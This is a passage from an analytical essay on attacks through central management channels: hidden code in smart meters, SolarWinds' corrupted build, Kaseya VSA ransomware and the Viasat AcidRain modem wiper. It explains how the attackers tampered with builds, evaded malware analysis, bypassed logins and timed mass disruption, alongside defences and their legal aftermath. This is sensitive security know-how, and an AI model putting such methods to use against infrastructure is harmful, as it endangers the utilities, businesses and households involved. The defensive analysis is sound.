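The most serious objection is that malicious code inside a meter could disconnect the power without a command sent through DCC. In *Squirrels, Grid Security and a Stuffed Rudd*, Hunn imagined a programmer at a meter manufacturer who hides code that disconnects millions of homes at the same future moment. The attackers in South Korea used a similar timer in 2013 so that the computers they wiped would fail together. Hunn had noted earlier, in *When Smart Meters get Hacked*, that just three suppliers were expected to make most of Britain's nearly 30 million electricity meters. The hidden code could also disable the meter's communications, leaving the utility unable to switch the power back on.

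Volume limits offer little help against this. An instruction to activate new software probably counts as critical, since it can affect a device's security, but a supplier that needs to update millions of meters will set a high limit for it.

Government and industry have responded with certification. According to the Smart Energy Code Company, independent laboratories test each model against the NCSC's requirements, and the NCSC certifies it before it can join the list of equipment that suppliers may communicate with through DCC. Testing against published requirements should catch many weaknesses, but it is less likely to find deliberately hidden code. Having several manufacturers limits the damage from any one of them, and Anderson and Fuloria saw some value in this diversity. With three large manufacturers, though, one could still reach roughly a third of the country.

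Hunn also disliked the number of companies involved. Different firms might make the electricity meter, the gas meter, the communications hub, the central network and the supplier's software, and he expected mistakes where their products met. He pointed to Nest, which designed its own thermostats, servers and applications, yet released an update that drained the thermostats' batteries and left customers in cold homes. Dividing control among separate companies makes it harder for one intruder to command every meter, but it also makes the system harder to test as a whole. Hunn doubted that the benefits of remote disconnection justified the risk. Carbon Brief's *The verdict on smart meter privacy, security and health concerns* reports the energy department's defence that the function helped customers switch providers and helped suppliers fight theft.

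Parliament's Science and Technology Committee examined the programme in 2016, and its members met GCHQ's experts. ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk* reports that the committee's interim chair, Tania Mathias, said GCHQ's involvement showed that the government took security seriously but that ministers would have to do more to convince the public. Much of the later public reassurance, including DCC's *Britain's secure smart meter network*, relied on GCHQ's reputation and on the meters not using the internet. A closed network keeps out strangers but does not stop an attack through a hijacked supplier, which is already connected to it. The volume limits are a better answer to Anderson and Fuloria, but they feature less in the publicity.

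Some meters cannot get a good wireless signal on the closed network, and ISPreview's *Energy Smart Meters May Soon Link via UK Home Broadband Connectivity* (2025) discusses plans to connect them through household broadband instead, which could expose them to the public internet. An attacker who reached a meter this way would still need valid signatures to disconnect it, unless the meter's software had a flaw like the router flaw that Mirai's operators were looking for in 2016.

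The evidence for the British system is mostly its rules and certification. None of these accounts describes a real attack that tested the volume limits, so it is hard to judge whether suppliers and DCC have set them low enough. Attackers are interested in small energy devices. According to Britain's system operator, NESO, attackers tried to disrupt Poland's energy system in December 2025 through distributed energy resources, which include small generators and batteries. The UK government has since proposed basic cybersecurity requirements for every company that holds an Ofgem licence. Small suppliers have few domestic customers, but an intruder in any one of their systems could send DCC properly signed commands.

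## SolarWinds, 2020: malicious code in a signed update

Hunn worried that a programmer at the manufacturer might hide code in British meters. In 2020, outsiders did something similar at SolarWinds, a network-management company in Texas. They altered its software while the company's machines were building it, and SolarWinds then signed the result and offered it to customers as an update.

The software, Orion, had about 33,000 customers, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. US federal agencies used it to monitor network activity and manage network devices, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The attack therefore compromised two management systems, first SolarWinds' update channel and then the Orion server in each customer's own management plane. An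 intruder on an Orion server starts from a machine built to contact the rest of the network, whereas M.E.Doc, the program that spread NotPetya, was only accounting software.

### Inside the build

SolarWinds does not know exactly when or how the intruders got in. It first dated the break-in to 4 September 2019, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2021). SolarWinds' later *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that they were inside for at least nine months before October 2019, which fits the January 2019 date that GAO attributes to the chief executive. The company ruled out a known, unpatched flaw. The most likely remaining explanations were an unknown flaw in another firm's product, password guessing and a deceived employee. Once inside, the intruders used stolen credentials, read some employees' email and copied files that probably contained Orion's source code. In October 2019,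 they tested whether they could add code to Orion.

A software company keeps the code its programmers write in a repository. A build server compiles that code into the program customers run, and the company signs the finished program. The intruders attacked the compilation step and did not change the code in the repository.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool of the same name that the attackers used. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, found the tool on a build server. SUNSPOT checked every second whether the compiler was running and, if so, whether it was compiling Orion. When it was, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, which researchers call SUNBURST. The compiler then read the altered file as usual. When the build ended, SUNSPOT restored the original, so a developer who opened the file later would have seen only SolarWinds'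 code.

The attackers tried to avoid causing a failed build, which would have sent developers looking for the cause. SUNSPOT made the swap only if the original file exactly matched the version the attackers had prepared for. The attackers suppressed any compiler warnings their code might trigger. They also seem to have built in a way to switch SUNSPOT off that let it finish any swap in progress first.

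SolarWinds signed one of the altered files on 24 March 2020, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). SolarWinds signed several more altered updates before the end of May. Customers' administrators downloaded them from the company's website and installed them as usual.

The signature was genuine, but SolarWinds had applied it to a file that already contained the backdoor, so every later check succeeded. Better protection for the signing key would have made no difference, because nobody stole the key. A customer who compared the download's fingerprint with the one SolarWinds published would have found a match. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the method could work against many other large software makers. This seems right, since most of them also compile their programs on central build servers.

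### From 18,000 customers to about a hundred

After installation, SUNBURST did nothing for 12 to 14 days. It then checked that the server belonged to an organization's network and looked for antivirus programs and tools for studying malware. It disabled some of these. If it found others, it waited and tried again.

Next, SUNBURST looked up a hostname under a domain that the attackers controlled. FireEye found that the hostname contained the name of the victim's internal network in coded form. This let the attackers see which organization the request came from and decide whether to pursue it. If they did, the reply directed SUNBURST to a second server, where it collected commands. The traffic imitated Orion's normal communication with SolarWinds.

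The attackers did not pursue most of the organizations they infected. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) found that most of the infected machines it examined had contacted the control domain and then shown no significant activity. Microsoft estimates that the attackers spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools, and began working inside the chosen networks as early as May. On those networks, SUNBURST installed a second program, usually built for the specific machine. The attackers made this program start separately from Orion so that a defender who found it would not be led back to the infected update. Because the copies differed, finding one also did little to help defenders find others.

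In June 2020, the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' build environment. Microsoft's explanation is that they had reached enough interesting targets. Leaving the code in place would have let them reach more of SolarWinds' customers, but each new build would have given the company another chance to notice it.

The widely reported figure of 18,000 is an upper limit on how many customers downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds rightly objects to reports that treat it as the number hacked. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers with no internet access, where SUNBURST could not receive commands. From a sample of the address lookup records, the company estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but the government's count is close to it. Anne Neuberger, the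 White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber, put the count at nine agencies and about 100 companies (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, Associated Press). GAO notes that the attackers also used other ways into their victims' networks, which may explain the small difference.

The attackers exploited about 0.6% of the customers they could have reached, by the government's figures. Neuberger said the potential access ["far exceeded the number of known compromises"], according to HSToday.

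FireEye discovered the campaign after noticing that someone had broken into its own systems, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. It published its findings on 13 December 2020, more than eight months after SolarWinds signed the altered file. Recovery took months, even though the victims' systems had kept working throughout. Each of the nine agencies had to remove the intruders and commission an independent review to confirm that they had gone. Most had finished by 12 March 2021, and officials expected the others to finish by the end of that month, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021). Investigators had less evidence than they wanted because agencies differed in how much data they had kept.

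### Turning the malware's stop condition against it

The attackers built a stop condition into SUNBURST. If looking up its control domain returned an address within certain ranges, the malware shut down and changed a setting so that it would not run again. Some of these ranges are reserved for private networks, which researchers often use to run malware in a laboratory, so the attackers may have wanted to keep SUNBURST from operating under observation.

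FireEye found the condition that made SUNBURST shut down and worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy, which managed the control domain's registration, to trigger it everywhere, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020). GoDaddy pointed every name under that domain to one Microsoft address, as Security Affairs' *SolarWinds backdoor kill switch* describes. The address was in one of the ranges on FireEye's list, so SUNBURST shut down the next time an infected server looked up its name.

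The stop condition worked only on copies still contacting the domain. FireEye also warned that the attackers had moved quickly to install other backdoors in the networks they cared about, and the stop condition had no effect on those. It closed this route into thousands of organizations the attackers had so far ignored, but the hundred or so they had entered still had to search their networks.

The attackers had in effect given their malware a central stop channel. SUNBURST evidently did not check who was using the channel, so anyone who controlled the domain could stop every copy. This helped the defenders, but the same weakness in a legitimate stop channel would let an outsider halt systems that their operators wanted to keep running.

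### Whether the same access could have destroyed systems

The investigating US agencies judged the campaign to be ["an intelligence gathering effort"], according to CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021). In April 2021, the US government formally blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, and imposed sanctions. To stay hidden, the attackers switched off some security services and, for short periods, event logging. They are not known to have disabled anything customers depended on for their work. SolarWinds is therefore strong evidence of how far a corrupted update can travel, but only indirect evidence about mass disabling.

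The main evidence that the attackers could have caused destruction is what SUNBURST could do. FireEye's list of its commands includes deleting files, ending programs, changing system settings and restarting the machine. SUNBURST could also write a new file to the server and run it, which is all an attacker needs to install a wiper. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Neuberger called the campaign "more than an isolated case of espionage" because of its scope. GAO says that supply chain attacks in general can destroy systems, and NotPetya had already shown that an attacker with access to an update channel may choose to do so.

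The attackers could almost certainly have wrecked many Orion servers. It is less clear whether they could have stopped whole organizations. Losing an Orion server leaves administrators unable to see or manage parts of their network, but the other computers keep running. To disable those computers too, the attackers would have had to misuse Orion's management functions or break into more machines. They did much of this work by hand in the networks they chose, and entered roughly 110 organizations in the seven months from May to December. At that pace, entering 18,000 would take almost a century. They were not trying to reach everyone, so this shows only that careful manual work does not scale. An attacker who wanted destruction could give up secrecy and automate the spread, as NotPetya's makers did.

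Isolating servers from the internet would have been a weaker defence against a wiper than it was against espionage. A server that could not reach the control domain was safe from SUNBURST, because the malware relied on instructions from that domain. A wiper programmed to run on a set date, like the one used in South Korea in 2013, can work without further instructions. Its makers would have to set the date late enough for most customers to install the update, which would also give defenders time to find it. But SUNBURST stayed hidden for more than eight months, so they could probably have waited without being discovered.

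Limiting what the Orion server could do inside the network would have helped more. If the server can read the status of other devices but has no credentials for changing them, an intruder who takes it over has to find another way to disable them. This is less convenient for customers, who then need a separate system to make changes.

The choice of product also mattered. SolarWinds checked more than 70 of its other products, including those of N-able, which it owned at the time, and found no trace of SUNBURST. A backdoor in N-central, N-able's RMM product, would have given the attackers a tool designed to run commands on the computers of MSPs' clients, so they would have needed much less manual work to get from the update to those computers.

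### Making builds harder to corrupt

In its May 2021 account, SolarWinds described its new build process, which compiles each product in three separate environments, with changing build systems and different user credentials, and compares the results. If an attacker corrupts one environment, the comparison shows that its version differs from the other two.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of secretly corrupting any one environment. If the three are independent, the chance of corrupting all of them is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A shared administrator or a shared flaw would make that chance much higher, as it would for a fleet divided among several consoles. The attacker could also target the system that compares the results. All three environments start from the same source code, so a malicious change in the repository would appear in every copy, and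 comparing them would not reveal it. Reviewing changes to the repository is a separate but more familiar task, because the programmers who work on the code can see it.

Comparing builds is difficult because compilers often insert details such as the time of the build, so two untampered builds of the same code can differ. Developers can make a build reproducible by removing these variations, so that the same source and tools always produce an identical file. Anyone with the source can then rebuild the program and check it against the version the vendor distributes. This would have exposed SUNBURST, because the repository was clean and a rebuild on an uninfected machine would not have matched the signed update. But Orion's code was not public, so only SolarWinds or someone it trusted could have done the check.

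A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code went into a program and which build system produced it. On its own, such a record would probably not have revealed the backdoor, because SUNSPOT changed a source file on the build server after the server had fetched it. The record would have correctly listed the clean source code that was fetched, even though the finished program contained a backdoor. Provenance is more useful when the build system is hard to tamper with, for instance because it creates a fresh machine for every build and discards it afterwards. SUNSPOT relied on a scheduled task to restart it whenever the server started up. If each machine had existed for only one build, the attackers would have had to break in again each time or corrupt the template used to create the machines.

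SolarWinds also reduced employees' access rights, extended multi-factor login and expanded its security monitoring. All of this comes from the company's own description, which it wrote when it badly needed to reassure customers and which includes no independent test of the new process.

Adoption elsewhere is easiest to see in open-source software, because outsiders can rebuild it. Debian, a free operating system, has worked for more than a decade to make its packages reproducible. By 2025, npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages, both accepted signed provenance records. These projects show that the methods are practical on a large scale, but not how many commercial makers of management software use them. Neither method would have stopped the 2026 attacks on customers of ConnectWise and N-able, because the intruders did not need to alter a build.

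### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

SolarWinds' share price fell more than 20% within days of the disclosure. The legal consequences took almost five years to resolve. On 30 October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy G. Brown.

In July 2024, the court dismissed much of the case. It held that the company's announcements to investors in December 2020 were not misleading and that most of its public statements before the attack were too vague to support a claim, according to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*. It also rejected the argument that the law on internal accounting controls covers cybersecurity controls. The surviving claims concerned the Security Statement, in which SolarWinds described its security practices.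 The court found that the SEC had adequately alleged that Brown had the state of mind required for fraud, and it imputed that state of mind to the company.

The parties told the court on 2 July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle. On 20 November, they instead agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, so the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. Neither side paid the other's costs under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), which the court approved, according to NYU Law. The SEC said in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that it had used its discretion to dismiss the case and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agreement does not explain what had changed since July.

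No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. The ruling on accounting controls probably matters more to other vendors. If the SEC had won that argument, it could have treated poor protection of a build server as a violation in itself. Instead, the claims that survived were about what SolarWinds had told people about its security, and a vendor can reduce the risk of such claims by promising less.

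## Kaseya, 2021: ransomware sent through an administration server

On 2 July 2021, criminals used VSA, an RMM product made by the American company Kaseya, to encrypt computers at up to 1,500 businesses within hours. They broke into VSA servers that customers ran themselves and sent out the ransomware as an ordinary administrative task, without tampering with Kaseya's software. The SolarWinds intruders had tampered with Orion, spent months choosing their targets, and entered about 110 organizations.

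The ransomware was REvil, also called Sodinokibi. Its developers let other criminals, called affiliates, use it in attacks in return for payment. Affiliates had attacked MSPs before, and Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021) notes that investigators later attributed the 2019 attack on Texas towns to REvil.

### From Kaseya to the dentist's office

Kaseya sold its remote management software, VSA, largely to managed service providers (MSPs). Each MSP installed a management agent on its clients' computers and controlled them all from a VSA server. Many of the clients were dentists' offices, small accounting firms and restaurants with fewer than 30 employees, according to Kaseya (2021). Such a business may never have heard of Kaseya, but anyone who controlled its MSP's server could run programs on all its computers.

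The agent had to install programs and change Windows settings that an ordinary user cannot change, so it ran with system-level privileges, and any program it started inherited them. It also wrote new files to the disk and ran them, as malware does. Probably to prevent false alarms, Kaseya required customers to exempt the agent's folders from antivirus checks, which left one of the most powerful programs on each computer among the least closely watched.

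### The "hot-fix"

The attackers first exploited a mistake in VSA's login routine. Truesec's *How the Kaseya VSA Zero-Day Exploit Worked* explains that the routine compared the password it received with stored values in several ways. If none matched, it accepted the login instead of refusing it, so the attackers needed a valid identifier for a managed device but no password.

Once logged in, they uploaded the ransomware and a file of their own code through a function that did not properly restrict what users could put on the server. They then used another flaw to make the server run that code. Two-factor authentication did not stop them because they did not need to log in to any of the accounts it protected. Huntress (2021) heard from one affected MSP that used it on every account and another that used it on all but two.

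The attackers' code then created a procedure, which is a set of commands that a VSA server sends to its agents, and named it "Kaseya VSA Agent Hot-fix". When the agents ran it, the procedure tried to turn off several protections in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program included with Windows, and then started the ransomware. Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details* states that the attackers used the product's standard functions and reports no evidence that they altered its code. A clean build process, the main remedy after SolarWinds, would not have prevented this attack.

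According to SentinelOne (2021), the attackers gave the ransomware a valid signature using a certificate stolen from a Canadian transport company, not Kaseya's. They also ran it inside an outdated but genuine copy of Microsoft's antivirus program, which security software tends to trust. Still, Sophos reports that several antivirus products detected the attack. The exempt folders helped the attackers install their files but did not stop every product from recognizing the encryption that followed.

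Cisco Talos (2021) saw the first malicious commands at about 10:30 am Eastern time, two hours before the encryption began. Huntress examined several servers' databases and found that the attackers had calculated the delay on each victim's computers so that they would all start encrypting at 12:30 pm. Sophos took these varying delays to be random, but Huntress's explanation is better. The coordinated start resembles the timer in the South Korean wiper of 2013. Huntress also saw signs that the attackers had disabled VSA administrators' accounts moments before the ransomware ran, so an MSP that noticed the attack might have been unable to use its own console to stop it.

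The attackers gave up some leverage in return for speed. Sophos found no apparent attempt to copy victims' data, which REvil's users often threatened to publish. It also found no evidence that the attackers had deleted Windows' automatic backup copies of files, so victims with that feature switched on may have been able to recover some of their work.

### Fewer than 60 customers, up to 1,500 businesses

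Kaseya counted fewer than 60 customers that the attackers had compromised directly, and fewer than 1,500 businesses further down the chain. (Cisco Talos gives the first figure as "at least 60", which reverses Kaseya's wording.) Truesec compares the 60 with about 35,000 VSA customers:

60 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 0.17%

1,500 ÷ 60 = 25 businesses for each compromised customer

The second figure is only a rough average, because both counts are upper limits. With the lowest estimates in Kaseya's press release, about 50 customers and 800 businesses, the average falls to 16. Huntress was tracking about 30 MSPs with well over 1,000 affected clients, or more than 33 each. The difference may be partly because some of the customers in Kaseya's count managed only their own computers.

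The 0.17% figure understates the attack's success. Kaseya's press release counts 35,000 customers in total, including those who used other products, but the attackers targeted VSA servers they could reach over the internet. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a group that finds and reports security flaws, counted 2,333 reachable VSA systems on 19 May (DIVD, 2021). Sixty is about 2.6% of those. If the attackers had compromised all 2,333 and reached 25 businesses through each, they would have reached about 58,000 businesses.

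It is uncertain why the attackers reached so few MSPs. Truesec estimates that they used about 60 valid device identifiers, which they seem to have had before the attack began, though nobody has shown how they got them. It suggests that a shortage of identifiers may have limited the attack. Truesec also found ways to carry out the attack without knowing an identifier in advance. If a shortage was the limit, most MSPs escaped because the attackers had not noticed an easier method.

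The attackers claimed to have infected more than a million devices, which would average about 670 for each of 1,500 businesses. A few large victims could raise the average, but the claim is hard to believe because so many of the clients had fewer than 30 employees.

One large victim was the Swedish supermarket chain Coop, which had to close hundreds of shops because its tills stopped working. Wikipedia's *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack* says the attack reached Coop through Visma, a Norwegian software company that managed some of its systems. The flaw was in a product that Visma used. WatchGuard's *MSPs* reports that the attack also affected 11 schools in New Zealand.

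Most victims faced a demand for $45,000, which would double after a week. The attackers also offered a universal decryption key for $70 million, close to what 1,500 victims would have paid at $45,000 each. They later lowered the price to $50 million.

### The warning in April

Kaseya had known about the login flaw for almost three months before the attack. According to *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure* (Breedijk, 2021), DIVD reported seven vulnerabilities to the company on 6 April. They included a way to run code on the server, a way to bypass two-factor authentication, and the login flaw, which combined leaked credentials with faulty login logic. By 20 May, Kaseya had released fixes for four of the seven.

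Kaseya took longer to fix the flaw in the login logic. It patched its own cloud service on 26 June, 81 days after DIVD's warning. Customers who ran their own servers were due to receive the fix on 7 July, according to CRN's *Kaseya Was Warned In April Of Vulnerability Exploited By REvil Gang*, but the attackers exploited the flaw on 2 July. Kaseya found no evidence that they had compromised any cloud customer, and the earlier fix is a likely reason.

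Breedijk praises Kaseya's response and defends DIVD's decision to keep the details secret. He compares the flaw to a car that starts when someone kicks its bumper in the right place. If a researcher tells all the owners, thieves will soon find out too, and even a vague hint about the bumper may be enough. But the secrecy also kept the MSPs from knowing about the danger, so they could not respond by taking their servers off the public internet or watching them more closely.

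DIVD's choice not to warn the public in April still seems reasonable. Kaseya was working on the flaws, and a warning could have prompted attackers to rush to exploit more than 2,000 servers that had no complete fix. Kaseya's decision to leave customers' servers until last may have been weaker, although it had some reason for it. When it later prepared its emergency repair, it again started with the cloud service because it controlled every part of that environment. DIVD did not publish the full technical details until 4 April 2022 (Oudshoorn, 2021, *DIVD-2021-00011*).

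### Kaseya switches off its own service

Kaseya learned of the attack at about 2 pm Eastern time, an hour and a half after the encryption began. Within an hour it shut down its cloud service, although no cloud customer had reported a problem. It also told its other customers by email, phone and notices inside VSA to switch off their servers.

Kaseya was using the same central position that made VSA attractive to the attackers. With one decision, it could stop every MSP on its cloud service from managing its clients' computers. But the servers under attack were the ones customers ran themselves, and Kaseya could only ask those customers to switch them off. DIVD scanned the internet to help it find servers that were still running. On 3 July, Kaseya reported one new compromise, at a customer that had left its server on.

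Kaseya said its quick response had saved thousands of businesses, but this is hard to verify. Most of the known damage had begun before the shutdown, and if Truesec is right about the identifiers, the attackers may not have been able to reach many more servers that day. Kaseya could not have known that, however. SentinelOne also saw attackers scanning for exposed VSA servers after the outbreak, so leaving the servers on would have been dangerous even if the original attackers had finished.

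The shutdown lasted much longer than Kaseya expected. On 2 July, the company hoped to restore its cloud service within 24 hours. It postponed the restart several times, once because of a problem during the rollout, and the last cloud customers came back online at 3:30 am on 12 July, according to Kaseya's *Updates Regarding VSA Security Incident* (2021). MSPs that had not been attacked therefore went more than nine days without their main tool for patching and supporting clients. Spammers exploited the wait by sending fake Kaseya notices, so Kaseya removed links and attachments from its real ones.

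Restarting the servers was also risky, because switching off a management server does not cancel the orders waiting in its queue. Huntress warned that if an MSP had switched off its server with ransomware procedures still queued, the server could send them out once it reconnected. Kaseya gave customers a tool to clear the queue first.

Kaseya released the patch for customers' servers on 11 July. Huntress confirmed that the patch blocked the attack and found that Kaseya had removed several of the web pages the attackers had used. Kaseya had also said that it would remove some older, rarely used functions, which was sensible because attackers could then no longer exploit them.

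### The FBI's decryption key

On 21 July, Kaseya obtained a universal decryption key from what it called a third party, and said it had not paid a ransom directly or indirectly. The key worked, but by then many businesses had spent almost three weeks restoring their systems in other ways.

In September 2021, the *Washington Post* reported that the FBI had obtained the key earlier by getting into REvil's servers. According to the newspaper's account, relayed in Schneier's *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key*, the FBI withheld the key because it was planning an operation against REvil and did not want to alert the group, and because a government assessment had found the harm to be less severe than officials first feared. Analysts thought an earlier release could have saved victims, including schools and hospitals, millions of dollars in recovery costs.

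The planned operation never took place. REvil's websites went offline first, according to The Hill's *FBI withheld decryption key for Kaseya ransomware attack for three weeks*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Bryan Vorndran of the FBI's Cyber Division defended the delay at a House hearing by comparing it to choosing a slower treatment that might eradicate a disease over a quicker but less effective one. The argument is reasonable if the operation has a good chance of success. But a decryption key loses much of its value within days, as victims rebuild their computers or give up on their files, so holding it back for an operation that achieved nothing harmed the businesses least able to wait.

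Police in Poland arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian REvil affiliate, in October 2021, and he was in American custody by March 2022. US prosecutors accused him of taking part in the Kaseya attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Ukrainian REvil Ransomware Affiliate Gets 13 Years in US Prison*. He pleaded guilty to 11 counts, and on 1 May 2024 a Texas court sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $16 million in restitution. The US Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme* links him to more than 2,500 attacks, with ransom demands of over $700 million. The government also obtained forfeiture of about 40 bitcoin and $6.1 million that it had traced to ransoms received by other members of the group.

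### Attacks on RMM software since 2021

The prosecutions did not deter others from attacking RMM software. In February 2024, ConnectWise disclosed a flaw in ScreenConnect, a remote-access product popular with MSPs, that let an outsider create an administrator account without logging in. Attackers were exploiting it within days, some to install ransomware. As with Kaseya, customers on the vendor's cloud service received the fix first, while those with their own servers had to install it themselves. ConnectWise also remotely suspended customers' servers that were still running a vulnerable version, which Kaseya had not been able to do. This protected MSPs who had not seen the warning, but it also showed that ConnectWise could disable servers on its customers' own premises.

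In January 2025, the maker of SimpleHelp, another RMM product, patched a flaw that let outsiders read files from its server. In June, CISA warned that ransomware groups had used unpatched copies to reach the customers of a company that sold billing software to utilities. The attack followed the same route as in 2021, but through a software supplier instead of an MSP. Unlike Kaseya's victims, the SimpleHelp victims could have installed a patch months earlier.

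The 2026 attacks on N-able's N-central followed the same pattern, but cloud servers were more likely than self-hosted ones to remain unpatched. Kaseya's cloud customers were safer in 2021 because Kaseya had already installed the crucial fix.

CISA and the FBI issued guidance for MSPs and their clients within two days of the Kaseya attack. In May 2022, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly advised MSPs to require multifactor login, limit each account's rights, keep logs and separate clients' networks. Only some of this would have helped against the Kaseya attackers, who bypassed the login and used a server that needed broad rights over every client. Keeping such servers off the public internet would have been a more direct defence.

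The agencies also told clients to make sure their contracts specified who was responsible for security. A large company can negotiate such terms and check whether its MSP follows them, but a small business such as a dentist's office usually hires an MSP because it lacks the expertise to do this.

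## Viasat, 2022: wiping satellite modems from the operator's network

Early on 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers wiped at least 40,000 satellite modems across Europe. They sent the wiper from inside the network that managed the modems. Unlike the criminals who attacked Kaseya's customers and offered to sell them a decryption key, these attackers asked for nothing and seem only to have wanted the modems to stop working.

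### One network, several companies

The modems connected homes and businesses to the internet through KA-SAT, a satellite serving Europe and parts of the Middle East. Viasat, a Californian company, completed its purchase of the satellite, its ground equipment and the related broadband business from the French operator Eutelsat in April 2021. Skylogic, a Eutelsat subsidiary based in Turin, still ran the ground equipment under a transition agreement, which Viasat expected to end later in 2022. Independent distributors sold the service, mostly to households.

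Viasat therefore did not run the systems that the attackers entered, and had little direct contact with the people who lost their connections. The attackers got in through a VPN, a gateway that let administrators reach the management network from the internet. Eutelsat said the VPN was in Turin, and outside researchers said Skylogic controlled it, according to Valentino, who investigated the attack for *Aerospace America* in late 2022. Gregory Falco, who co-wrote a Johns Hopkins University study of the attack, wondered whether the attackers had chosen Viasat because the network was changing hands. Nobody has shown that this was the reason, but a handover can make it unclear who is responsible for securing a VPN.

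Skylogic ran only the consumer partition of the network for Viasat. Viasat itself managed aircraft and government customers on the same satellite, and says the attack did not affect them. This separation limited how far the attack reached, although Viasat had created it partly to manage traffic.

### From a failed login to 40,000 dead modems

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2023, Viasat's chief information security officer, Mark Colaluca, gave the fullest account of the intrusion. On 23 February 2022, someone tried and failed several times to log in to the Turin VPN. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* dates these attempts to 5 pm local time, while CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* says they started at about 6 pm. Hours later, the intruder found a credential that worked.

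The intruders first reached servers that recorded how many modems were online and held information about each one. They then moved to a server that delivered files to the modems. Slowik (2024), in *Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT Incident & Implications for Distributed Communication Environments*, places this activity at around midnight and says the attackers deployed the wiper over the next three to four hours.

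The number of connected modems had been falling gradually. At about 04:15 UTC, Viasat and Skylogic saw modems across Europe begin leaving the network in much larger numbers. This went on for about 45 minutes, and the lost modems did not try to reconnect. They included most of the modems that had been active in Ukraine. A few may have failed later, since one owner told the security researcher Ruben Santamarta that his had stopped at about 08:00 UTC.

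About twelve hours passed between the first failed login and the mass failure, whereas the SolarWinds intruders had spent months inside their victims' networks. The KA-SAT attackers must still have prepared beforehand, because they had a wiper ready that worked on the modems.

Researchers at SentinelOne named the wiper AcidRain. It overwrote the modem's flash memory, which holds a device's software while the power is off, and then restarted the modem, which could no longer join the network. AcidRain tried every name a storage area might have instead of using a list of the areas in this particular modem. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen suggest in *AcidRain* that the wiper's makers either did not know the modem's software well or wanted a tool they could reuse on other devices.

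Colaluca said that the attack had disabled between 40,000 and 45,000 modems, out of 110,000 to 120,000 in service. The lowest and highest shares consistent with those figures are:

40,000 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 33%

45,000 ÷ 110,000 ≈ 41%

*Defending KA-SAT* (Colaluca, 2023) reports that Viasat's engineers established in less than 36 hours that something had overwritten the modems' flash memory. Repairing the damage took far longer. Viasat stressed that the modems were not permanently unusable, because their electronics were intact and a factory reset would restore them. Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) reports that Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said the modems had to go back to the factory. Both descriptions can be true if the reset needed equipment that customers did not have.

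Some modems were repaired over the air, but for many others replacement was quicker. By 30 March Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to its distributors, enough to replace between two-thirds and three-quarters of those lost. Viasat said the network itself was fully stable within several days, but CISAC's *Russo-Ukrainian War Highlights Cyber Threats to Satellite Communications* reports that many terminals were still offline more than two weeks later, and thousands never came back into use.

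AcidRain locked the operator out of its own modems by wiping their software. Anderson and Fuloria had feared a similar lockout of smart meters, but by an attacker who changed the keys. A modem without working software could not receive a repair over the satellite link, so in most cases someone had to deliver a new one.

### Floods that kept modems offline

A second attack overlapped with the first. At about 03:02 UTC, more than an hour before the mass failure, Viasat detected heavy malicious traffic from several modems in Ukraine, or from equipment connected to them. The traffic made it hard for other modems to stay online. When staff forced the offending modems off the network, others took their place.

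The attackers flooded the network with requests for network addresses. Viasat's servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, according to CyberScoop. Modems that lost their connection during the flood could not reconnect because the servers were too busy to answer them. After Viasat blocked the flood, the attackers switched to messages that made the network disconnect particular terminals. They changed their method again as the defenders responded, and continued the attacks for weeks.

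Slowik argues that at least two teams were probably involved. One entered the management network in Turin and used it once, to send the wiper. The other worked from customers' equipment, started before the break-in at Turin and continued long after the wiper ran. The second team also targeted individual terminals, and the intruders in Turin had little time to supply it with a list in the few hours between the break-in and the floods. Slowik sees no sign that the two teams coordinated, although both may have answered to the same command.

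The order of events also gives this view some support. A modem has to be online to receive a management command, so the wiper could not immediately reach any modem that the floods had knocked off the network before 04:15. A single team would have had good reason to send the wiper first and then start the floods to obstruct repairs. Santamarta suggested instead that the floods were meant to distract Skylogic's engineers. That is possible, but it would not explain why the floods continued for weeks after the distraction had served its purpose.

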